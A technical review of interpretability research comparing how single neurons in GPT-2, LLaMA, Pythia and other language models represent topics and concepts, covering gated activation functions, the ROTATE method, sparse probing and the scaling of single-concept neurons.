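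**Training data beyond Wikipedia.** Meta trained LLaMA on more text, and more varied text, than OpenAI used for GPT-2. Some of LLaMA's neurons may therefore represent concepts that Wikipedia rarely covers, such as those specific to program code, and word statistics from Wikipedia would miss them. Familiarity with Wikipedia cannot alone explain the difference between the models, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia articles from GPT-2's training data and Meta included them in LLaMA's. The pool sizes offer little support for the idea that Wikipedia rarely covers the concepts in LLaMA's neurons. On the direct path, LLaMA's pools yield only slightly fewer Wikipedia words than random pools, and on the complete path the positive pools yield many more. A better test would repeat the procedure with word statistics from code or general web text.

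Rebuilding words from fragments may lose information about what a neuron promotes. The problems with shared fragments and the use of lower case make this explanation credible. For example, a neuron that promotes the capitalised token "London" gets no credit for the word unless its pool also contains the fragments of "london". One could measure the effect by applying LLaMA's version of the procedure, with rebuilt words and the lower threshold, to GPT-2 and seeing how far GPT-2's scores fall. Without such a run, we can't say how much of the gap between the families is due to the models themselves.

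There is independent evidence that some neurons in this family have clear topics. Avrahamy and colleagues recount that Hong and colleagues (2025) identified neurons in Llama-2-7B that each strongly promote one coherent concept. Switching such a neuron off made the model worse at producing knowledge about its concept. Llama 2 uses the same tokenizer as the first LLaMA models, so a neuron can have a recognisable topic in its vocabulary projection despite the word fragments. But Hong and colleagues searched for these neurons, so we can't infer from them how common such neurons are.

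### Does LLaMA represent topics outside single neurons?

If the explanation based on spreading is right, topics should still be present in LLaMA as a whole. *Deep de Finetti* provides a test, because it applied the classifiers that found topic information in GPT-2 to Llama 2 as well, and to two sizes of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

The title refers to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about sequences whose probability does not depend on their order. For such sequences, predicting the next item is equivalent to first estimating a hidden variable θ:

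p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) × p(θ | words so far) dθ

If θ is a document's mix of topics, a model that predicts words well should implicitly estimate that mix. Word order matters in real text, but much less for working out what a document is about, so the researchers expected the theorem to hold approximately for topics.

The mix of topics for each document came from a standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, trained on each collection with either 20 or 100 topics. The classifiers were linear and usually took the language model's last layer as input. The table gives the percentage of documents for which the classifier and the topic model agreed on the main topic. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

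| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 62.6 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 62.9 | 43.2 | 85.3 | 69.9 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
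| BERT large | 55.2 | 38.9 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |
| Random guessing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Llama 2 does about as well as GPT-2 on the newsgroup posts, even though it has 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. It scores slightly lower on the Wikipedia articles, but the validation set has only 60 of these, so the 1.2-point gap between Llama 2 and GPT-2 large with 20 topics amounts to less than one article. The newsgroup results are far more reliable because they come from 7,532 posts, and they show no loss of topic information from GPT-2 to Llama 2.

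Random guessing is a weak baseline here because even the untrained GPT-2 beats it by a wide margin. A classifier can use random vectors to recognise words that are typical of a topic. On the newsgroup posts, which have 20 topics, the trained model scores about 35 points above the untrained one and about 57 points above random guessing.

*Deep de Finetti* also reports that earlier and later layers encode topics equally well. This may be because a classifier needs little more than the words themselves, which are available from the first layer on. In an experiment with artificial documents, a simple model that gave each word a vector and ignored word order predicted the main topic in 85.8% of the easiest documents, slightly better than a small transformer at 82.8%.

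The classifier's accuracy also depends on what the transformer has learned. The researchers generated five sets of artificial documents, each with its own topics, and trained one transformer on each set. Classifiers did well only when the transformer had learned from documents with the same topics. In a separate test on about 700,000 tokens from the newsgroup posts, GPT-2 predicted text slightly better where the classifier had the topic right, even after the researchers accounted for position and document. This correlation does not establish that GPT-2 uses the topic information.

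Llama 2 therefore does represent topics, but as with GPT-2, the classifiers do not show whether single neurons represent them. The classifiers also measured what the model represents about a text it has read, whereas Lim and Lauw examined which words a neuron promotes. Even if a model represented topics equally well in both respects, they might appear in only one of the two tests.

### Separating the concepts in one neuron

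Avrahamy and colleagues suspect that a neuron's concepts may not show up among the tokens it promotes most, because the effects of several concepts overlap in its weights. They designed ROTATE to separate the concepts before reading off the tokens.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's variation comes from a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

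Kurtosis here is calculated from the scores that vocabulary projection gives to all tokens. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 0. The kurtosis would be about 95 if a neuron raised the scores of 1% of tokens equally and left the rest unchanged, and −2 if it raised half of them. A neuron with one narrow concept should affect few tokens strongly and so have a high kurtosis. The neurons that Hong and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B fit this pattern. Their median kurtosis was higher than the kurtosis of 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. In another model, OLMo-2 7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learns.

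The method starts with a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a nearby vector v of the same length with a higher kurtosis. To get v, it reflects w in a plane and adjusts the plane step by step to minimise

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards a high kurtosis. The remaining terms penalise v for pointing in a different direction from w, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, so that it finds something new. After 50 rounds, all done without running the model on text, it has 50 vectors, which Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels.

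In one layer 18 neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, channels from the input weights include "instructions" and "directions", "loyalty" and "allegiance", and "accept" and "acceptance". Channels from the output weights include "follow", "orders" and "obedience". Together, these channels suggest the neuron deals with following orders, although another input channel concerns charges and fees.

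Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, a smaller model from Google. They had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and from matching texts. For the first test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. For the second test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked to pick the right channel description from five. The main comparison was with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to split a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. The table shows the better of two versions of that comparison.

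| Model and layer | First test: ROTATE | First test: autoencoder | First test: random | Second test: ROTATE | Second test: autoencoder | Second test: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

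LLaMA channels pass the first test two to three times as often as the random baseline. The 71% for layer 18 is not comparable with the similar figure Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for vocabulary projection, because their test was easier to pass by chance.

The researchers chose these layers because their weights should align well with the vocabulary. In Llama's earlier layers 4 and 8, about half of the channels passed the first test, and the second test gave 41% and 36%. These results are weaker than in layers 18 and 22 but still well above chance. In Gemma, between 43% and 47% of channels passed the first test in all five layers tested, so results don't always peak in the later layers.

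For output weights, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's vector, inserted the remainder into the model in place of a token, and prompted the model to describe it. The removed channel's top tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent in the answers. When they removed a different channel from the same neuron, those tokens became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with a wide spread. The channels therefore seem to represent separate parts of what a neuron contributes.

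The team also combined the channel descriptions to describe 150 whole neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of the Llama model. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained a text that activated the neuron. On texts with strong but not extreme activations, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a leading method based on activating texts. On the texts with the highest activations, they nearly tied with a method that combined activating texts and vocabulary projection.

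In a control directly relevant to Lim and Lauw's approach, Avrahamy and colleagues took the ordinary vocabulary projection of 20 Gemma neurons and split its ranking into successive groups of 50 tokens. 10% of these groups passed the first test, and the second test gave 4%, well below chance. For 20 neurons, 97.1% of the top tokens in ROTATE's channels ranked outside the top 200 of the ordinary projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. If Llama neurons behave similarly, a pool of the 900 highest-ranked tokens would miss most of what ROTATE finds, and the direct path could look random even for neurons with clear concepts.

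The median rank also raises a question about ROTATE, because it is close to the middle of the vocabulary, the average rank of a randomly chosen token. The neuron's weights as a whole therefore don't favour most of a channel's top tokens. The test results suggest that the channels are still specific to their neurons, since descriptions based on other neurons' channels do much worse. But those results, like the ranks, come mainly from input weights. The evidence that a channel in the output weights promotes its tokens comes from the experiment with inserted vectors, which is further removed from how the model normally processes text.

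ROTATE also works only for concepts that correspond to tokens, so it would miss, for example, a neuron that tracks position in the text. Avrahamy and colleagues say the method could be applied to neurons without gates, such as those in GPT-2, but they tested it only on gated models. Their results make it likely that many neurons in a Llama model have recognisable concepts, but don't show whether they have more or fewer than neurons in GPT-2.

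## Is a neuron in LLaMA the same kind of thing as a neuron in GPT-2?

GPT-2 and LLaMA neurons work the same way on the output side but not on the input side. A GPT-2 neuron can add its output weights strongly but can barely subtract them, whereas a LLaMA neuron can do either strongly. Methods developed for GPT-2 often assume that a neuron only adds, so researchers who apply them to LLaMA can miss or misread much of what a neuron does.

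### From GELU to SwiGLU

For a GPT-2 neuron with input weights w and a constant b, the activation is:

a = GELU(w · x + b), where GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95 and GELU(−1) is −0.16. The function never falls below −0.17.

LLaMA uses SwiGLU, one of several gated activation functions that Noam Shazeer described in 2020. A LLaMA neuron has gate weights g as well as linear weights w:

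a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish alone is very similar to GELU, with a minimum of −0.28. What changes the neuron's behaviour is the multiplication by the linear value w · x, which can be any positive or negative number. This gives four combinations of signs:

| Gate input g · x | Linear value w · x | Swish of gate input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
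| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

Suppose a token's unembedding vector has a dot product of 1 with the neuron's output weights. By the formula from Geva and colleagues, an activation of 2.64 multiplies the token's probability by 14 before rescaling, and an activation of −2.64 divides it by 14. A GPT-2 neuron can also multiply the probability by 14, but its minimum activation lowers the probability by only 16%.

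Activations with a negative gate input are usually smaller (reaching 2.64 would take a linear value of about −9.5), but they still matter. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers clamped only the negative gate inputs of a few unusual neurons per layer in several model families, and the models became much worse at predicting text. These neurons' negative values distinguished function words such as determiners and prepositions from one another, most strongly in early layers.

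### "Promoted" and "suppressed" can trade places

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. If we reverse the signs of both w and v, the two minus signs cancel and the neuron's contribution stays the same for every input, but the tokens at the top and bottom of its vocabulary projection swap places. GPT-2 neurons lack this symmetry because GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

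Training starts from random weights, so it is equally likely to arrive at either version of a gated neuron. The tokens that neurons promote should therefore look like the tokens they suppress when averaged over many neurons, as Lim and Lauw found for LLaMA on the direct path.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* distinguishes prediction neurons, which strongly promote a small group of tokens, from suppression neurons, which strongly suppress such a group. In GPT-2, the most extreme scores in the vocabulary projection are positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. In LLaMA, the symmetry makes the sign of these scores arbitrary, so a researcher also has to know which sign the activation takes on real text to tell the two types apart.

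A list of a GPT-2 neuron's highest activations leaves out only activations near or slightly below zero. For a LLaMA neuron, such a list also leaves out every text in which the neuron strongly subtracts its output weights, which may be half of what the neuron does. Automated tests can miss these texts too. The sentence test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues rewards a higher average activation, so an accurate description of texts that make the activation strongly negative would fail.

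### Comparing a neuron's input and output weights

A neuron whose input and output weights point in similar directions tends to strengthen whatever it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used this idea to classify, from the weights alone, every neuron in 12 gated models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

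Gerstner and Schütze compared the output weights with both the linear weights and the gate weights. For the gate weights they ignored the sign of the cosine, because training could have produced either of two equivalent versions of the neuron, which have opposite signs. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size was at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees or less. They call this cut-off permissive, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would hardly ever reach it, since their cosine is typically about 0.016 in size.

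The two cosines give six classes. Gerstner and Schütze took the examples from the last four layers of OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU neurons, and chose ones they expected to be interpretable.

| Class | Linear and output weights | Gate and output weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Promotes "review" when it is already a likely next word |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Promotes "well" after "Oh" |
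| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Weakens an existing signal for or against "again" |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Promotes "these" when the model expects words like "nowadays" |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Promotes "when" if time-related words are likely but "when" is not |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Promotes "there" when the context calls for a place |

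In the "well" neuron, the gate weights and linear weights are nearly perpendicular, yet both respond to signs that "well" is coming. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that used (1, 0) for both sets of weights would activate positively for half of all directions in the plane, while a neuron that used one vector for each set would activate strongly and positively only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. A gated neuron can therefore respond more selectively than a GPT-2 neuron, but neither input vector fully identifies the concept alone.

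Gerstner and Schütze present Llama-3.2-3B as representative of the 12 models. In this model, 75% of neurons have output orthogonal to the directions they read. The other 25% write to a direction they also read, and this share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28, a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.39. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. In the late layers, such neurons are fewer and often belong to the proportional change or depletion classes.

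Neurons in the orthogonal class do not cluster around a cosine of zero, and many have weights that lean towards enrichment without reaching the cut-off. In all 12 models, the median cosine between linear and output weights is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, although the first layer varies between models. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in later layers.

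Size alone can't explain this pattern, because three of the models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-1B) have fewer parameters than GPT-2 XL. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream represents Ireland, as a first step in recalling facts. They had not yet tested this by switching the neurons off.

Gerstner and Schütze also contrast their results with earlier work on GPT-2, which found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers, and conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. But they infer what a neuron does from its weights, which is only safe if the gate input is usually positive. As they point out, when the gate input is negative, Swish reverses the sign, so a conditional enrichment neuron weakens the direction it would otherwise strengthen.

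### What GLUScope shows for each sign case

For *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data. For each neuron and combination of signs, they recorded how often the combination occurred and the average and extreme values of the gate input, its Swish value, the linear value and the activation. The GLUScope website shows these figures for a few selected neurons, with 16 text examples for each entry. Older tools typically list only the highest activations overall.

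One of their two usage examples is a search for patterns across many neurons. They found a strong negative correlation between the cosine similarity of a neuron's linear and output weights and the share of tokens for which its gate input is positive. Neurons whose weights look more like enrichment therefore tend to have negative gate inputs more often, and when the gate input is negative, they do the opposite of enrichment.

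The other example is the "again" neuron from the last layer of OLMo-7B. In the version of the weights that GLUScope uses, its output weights point towards "again", while its gate and linear weights both point away from it. For 67.7% of tokens, the gate input was positive and the linear value negative, which made the activation negative. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two values to have the same sign and the activation to be mostly positive, because the gate and linear weights are similar. For the strongest negative activations, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

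The neuron was much easier to interpret on the 17.3% of tokens for which both values were negative. In the texts with the highest activations in this group, "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word, for example after "once", and the neuron made it more likely. These activations reached at most 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its strongest positive or negative activations would have missed them.

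A researcher who read only the output weights would conclude that this neuron promotes "again", although it suppresses "again" on most tokens. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze had described the same neuron with the signs of the linear and output weights reversed, which would have led the researcher to conclude that it suppresses "again".

### Does the contrast with GPT-2 hold up?

In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), Oh, Ahn and Yu tested how far weights reveal whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it responds to. They ran models on text and calculated how small changes to the residual stream would affect each neuron's activation. Averaging these effects over many positions gives the direction the neuron effectively responds to, including the gate's influence. They then checked whether the neuron's output weights pointed with or against this direction.

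In the first layer of OLMo-1B, the linear and output weights oppose each other in only one neuron in 200, but by the effective measure, the figure is 199 in 200. Most of these neurons therefore appear to strengthen their input but actually weaken it, because the gate is negative. For example, with a gate input of −1, raising the linear value from 3 to 4 lowers the activation from −0.81 to −1.08, so the neuron subtracts a larger multiple of its output weights when the input matches its linear weights more closely.

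Model size doesn't explain this result. Oh and colleagues trained GELU models with 123.6 million parameters and SwiGLU models with 123.5 million on the same kind of text. In the GELU models, the weights gave the right sign for about 99% of neurons, but the SwiGLU models showed the same mismatch in early layers as OLMo-1B. When the researchers excluded the influence of the linear and gate weights at positions where the gate input was negative, the two measures agreed for 90% to 92% of neurons in every gated model they tested.

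The apparent difference between early enrichment in gated models and early depletion in GPT-2 may thus come largely from reading the weights without the gate. Oh and colleagues did not test LLaMA, but LLaMA uses the same activation function as OLMo-1B, and the correlation in OLMo-7B is in the same direction. The GPT-2 result is also somewhat uncertain. In a replication of GPT-2 small, the share of neurons whose weights are opposed, even slightly, rises with depth, and in the first layer it differs from the effective share by 35 percentage points. The inputs to some GPT-2 neurons are also often in the range where GELU slopes downwards.

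### What to adjust before comparing the two families

For LLaMA, a test of promoted tokens should cover both ends of each neuron's ranking, since the neuron can promote tokens at either end. The random baseline then also needs two pools per neuron, because the better of two pools will score higher than a single pool even by chance. The signs of the activation on real text should determine how much weight each end gets. In GPT-2, the positive pool covers nearly everything a neuron strongly promotes.

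On the input side, researchers need to collect LLaMA's activating texts separately for each sign combination, including those with small activations. If they read the input weights directly, it matters which set they use. Avrahamy and colleagues described Llama neurons from the gate weights because, they report, the gate's activation is mostly positive. This is reasonable for layers 18 and 22, where they did their main tests, but may work less well in early layers. By the end of training, 84% of neurons in the first quarter of OLMo-1B had a negative average gate input.

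Neuron counts also need care. Each gated neuron has extra input weights, so a gated model has fewer neurons than an ungated model with the same number of parameters. Oh and colleagues gave each SwiGLU layer 2,046 neurons instead of 3,072 to match the size of their GELU model. If both models had the same number of topical neurons, their share of all neurons would be 50% higher in the gated model.

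These adjustments make a comparison fairer, but GPT-2 and LLaMA would still differ in size, tokenizer and training data. The matched models from Oh and colleagues avoid this problem, since both versions use GPT-2's tokenizer. Running Lim and Lauw's procedure on them would show how much the activation function alone changes the topics in single neurons.

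## Do larger models have more neurons that stand for one concept?

In the model families that researchers have tested, larger models seem to have more neurons that stand for one concept, and the clearest of these neurons also become more selective. But the total number of neurons grows faster, so neurons that stand for one concept make up a smaller share of the total. Size is easier to study within one family because its models usually share a tokenizer, an activation function and training data. None of these tests included a LLaMA model.

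### Testing concepts with a few neurons

Lim and Lauw start with a neuron and ask which topics it has, whereas *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) starts with a concept and looks for neurons that detect it. The study covers seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same texts in the same order. They range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Like GPT-2, Pythia has GELU neurons without gates.

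The team tested more than 100 concepts, including the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and the occupation of a person named in the text. For each concept, they ran the model on texts with and without it and trained sparse probes to predict from the activations whether the concept is present. A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons:

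score = c₁ × a₁ + … + cₖ × aₖ + b

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the coefficients c₁ to cₖ and the constant b. The probe predicts that the concept is present if the score is above zero. With k = 1, the probe measures how well a single neuron detects the concept. For concepts that apply to a whole passage, such as its language, the probe uses each neuron's average activation over the passage.

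Choosing the k neurons is hard because each layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10²⁹ possible sets of eight. So Gurnee and colleagues used shortcuts, such as ranking neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept. To compare model sizes, they trained probes on fewer and fewer neurons, from 256 down to one, each time keeping those with the largest coefficients.

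They tested each probe on new texts and measured its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) and its recall (the share of all positive cases that it finds). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a collection has 100 French passages, and a probe labels 120 passages as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is 0.82.

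Across models and concepts, using the best layer for each, the average F1 score was about 0.83 for a well-chosen single neuron and 0.57 for a random one. Eight random neurons together reached 0.76, so even a fairly high score is weak evidence that a model has neurons dedicated to a concept.

### Dedicated neurons, split concepts and no change

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to detect a concept equally well, but the trend varied greatly between concepts. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with a few neurons as model size increased, and some had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models did better with few neurons than the largest.

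Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for these differences. One is that models learn features roughly in order of how much they help prediction. A small model already represents parts of speech, while rarer features appear only in larger models. The other is that a larger model can split a concept. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting online. No single neuron then detects all capitalised words, so the probe's score falls even though the model has more neurons that represent a clear concept.

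Splitting means that a fixed list of concepts can underestimate how many single-concept neurons a large model has. Searching for the best neuron has the opposite effect. Pythia 70M has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons and Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384, so the larger model has many more candidates, and one of them is more likely to fit a given concept by luck. Testing on new texts does not remove this advantage. Neither does the random control for the comparison between sizes, because it used k random combinations of neurons without searching for good ones.

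### Compound words in early layers, context in middle layers

The same study found a difference between layers when it tested 21 compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For "social security", the probe had to distinguish the full phrase from "social" followed by another word and "security" preceded by another word. In the early layers, many single neurons did this almost perfectly.

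But those neurons also activated for many unrelated phrases when the team ran the models on a much wider range of text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On an even larger collection of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so looking only at those 20 would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

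A model can still recognise "social security" by combining such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all activate for this phrase but have little else in common. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. This form of superposition causes very little of the usual interference, which is worst when several features occur together, because only one two-word phrase can end at any given position.

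The weights also suggest that superposition is more common in early layers. A neuron shared by many features needs to ignore weak matches, which it can do with large input weights and a strongly negative constant b. In all seven models, this combination was much more pronounced in the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues note, however, that other causes could produce the same weights.

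Some neurons in the middle layers seem to represent the context of a whole passage. One responds to French text and another to patent documents. A neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, activates on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. A context feature applies to many tokens in a row and coincides with many other features, so sharing a neuron with them would cause more interference than it does for phrases.

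The team set these neurons' activations to zero to test what they do. In Pythia 70M, removing one French neuron increased the model's prediction error on French passages by 8% and had little effect on other languages. In Pythia 6.9B, the increase was only 0.2%.

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) repeated the French experiment in three Pythia models. It also found smaller effects in larger models, and took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines with size. But a neuron can respond only to French without being very important for French. Pythia 6.9B has 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M, and removing one has an effect 40 times smaller. That is roughly the expected result if the larger model divides the same work among more neurons, each of which could still respond only to French.

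### What precision and recall can reveal

The interpretation of a low F1 score depends on whether precision or recall is low. A neuron with high recall but low precision responds to nearly every case of the concept, but also to other things. It may be polysemantic or represent a broader concept than the one tested. If precision is high but recall is low, the neuron may represent a narrower concept.

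Two neurons in Pythia 6.9B each respond to a recognisable pattern that does not fit a standard grammatical category. One responds to all passive verbs, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. The other responds to most verbs but not to passive ones.

A neuron can have a high F1 score for one concept and still respond to others. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings. The researchers had used random tokens as negative examples, and these rarely include headings, so confusing headings with titles barely lowered the score. For this reason, they say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, since a rare second concept might appear only in texts that nobody checked.

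A concept can also need several neurons without being in superposition. To detect athletes, a probe may need to combine separate neurons for baseball, basketball and other sports, each with its own clear meaning. Other concepts have no small set of neurons that represents them. Sparse probes did poorly at detecting falsehood, for example, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,000 neurons.

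### Counting neurons that recur in other models

In *Rosetta Neurons*, a study of image models, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) look for neurons that activate on the same inputs as a neuron in an independently trained model. They call these Rosetta neurons, and finding them doesn't require a list of concepts. Two models may well each develop a neuron for the same useful concept, but they are unlikely to each develop one for the same arbitrary mixture of concepts.

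The 2026 study used four families of language models: GPT-2, Pythia, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The researchers compared models of similar size from different families in four steps:

1. They ran both models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text.
2. Because tokenizers differ, they divided the text only where both models have a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece.
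3. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. For two models with 500,000 neurons each, this takes 250 billion correlations.
4. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. If neuron A is closest to neuron B, but B is closer to some other neuron in A's model, A and B do not count as a pair.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. It followed a power law:

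Rosetta neurons = c × Nᵅ

N is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest models had about 40,000 neurons, and the largest, with around 30 billion parameters, had about 2 million. The table shows what this 50-fold increase implies for different exponents.

| Exponent α | Rosetta neurons multiply by | Their share of all neurons falls to |
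|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 31% |

With an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons grows about tenfold while their share falls to about a fifth.

The growth in matches comes from what trained models have in common, rather than from the extra chance matches that searching among more neurons could produce. Dravid and colleagues found no such growth in their baseline of untrained networks. When they kept the trained models but shuffled the text positions for one of them, so that each activation lined up with the wrong text, only 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend. The growth persisted when they counted only neurons with a match in two other families, or when they allowed a neuron to be among the several closest matches instead of the closest.

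The power law fits the data closely, but there are few data points. The comparison between Pythia and GPT-2 has only three pairs of models, and a line can fit three points well by chance. The evidence that growth is slower than proportional therefore comes mostly from the comparisons between Pythia and OPT, with six pairs, and between OPT and Qwen-2.5, with five.

### Why the share might shrink

In small artificial networks, the number of monosemantic neurons also rises with the total number of neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) trained networks on data with 512 features and found many monosemantic neurons even in networks with fewer neurons than features. Once there were more neurons than features, adding neurons barely improved performance and mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones.

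Dravid and colleagues assume that language models never reach that point, because larger models keep learning new features. They explain the power law by treating clean representation as a limited resource that the model must divide among features.

They rank features by importance, meaning how much each one helps to reduce the model's prediction error. Importance falls as a power of rank, so the feature with rank r has importance

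wᵣ = C × r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

Each feature also has an isolation score sᵣ, based on the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the part of that neuron's variation that comes from the feature divided by the part that comes from everything else. A score of 0 means that no neuron isolates the feature at all. With a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variation.

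The benefit of isolating a feature is wᵣ × log(1 + sᵣ). The logarithm comes from information theory, where it describes how much information a noisy measurement provides about a signal if both follow a normal distribution. It makes an increase in a low score more valuable than the same increase in a high one. Raising the score sᵣ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds 0.09.

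The scores also have a budget. Each neuron's activation can vary only so much, and some noise is always present, so the sum of all scores can't exceed κ × N, where κ is a constant. The model should then maximise the total benefit within this budget:

maximise Σ wᵣ × log(1 + sᵣ), with Σ sᵣ ≤ κ × N

At the optimum, a little more isolation must bring the same benefit for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some of the budget from one feature to another would help. The benefit of a small increase in sᵣ is wᵣ / (1 + sᵣ), so this must equal some constant λ. If r₀ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, then λ = C × r₀^(−β), and solving for sᵣ gives

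sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and sᵣ = 0 beyond.

The sum of these scores grows approximately as r₀^β. Since the budget grows in proportion to N, r₀ must grow as N^(1/β). Suppose matching detects only features whose score is above a fixed threshold. The number of these is a constant fraction of r₀, so it also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N because β is greater than 1.

As an example, take β = 2 and a threshold of 3. If r₀ is 100 in a small model, multiplying the number of neurons by about four raises it to 200:

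| Rank of feature | Score in small model | Score in large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

The large model has four times as many neurons as the small one but only twice as many features above the threshold (100 versus 50), so the share of neurons that match a feature is half as large. The feature with rank 10, already clean in the small model, is much cleaner in the large one. The feature with rank 75 crosses the threshold, and the one with rank 250 remains fully mixed with others.

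Under the model, neurons that isolate a feature better also match more closely between language models. If a feature has the same score s in two language models and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the two neurons have a correlation of s / (1 + s). This is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.99 for a score of 99.

Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently, so the model can fit any exponent below 1 and does not predict the one they found. They also simulated the process and recovered the expected exponents, but they gave the simulated neurons isolation scores from the formula. The simulation therefore confirms that the matching procedure can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces it.

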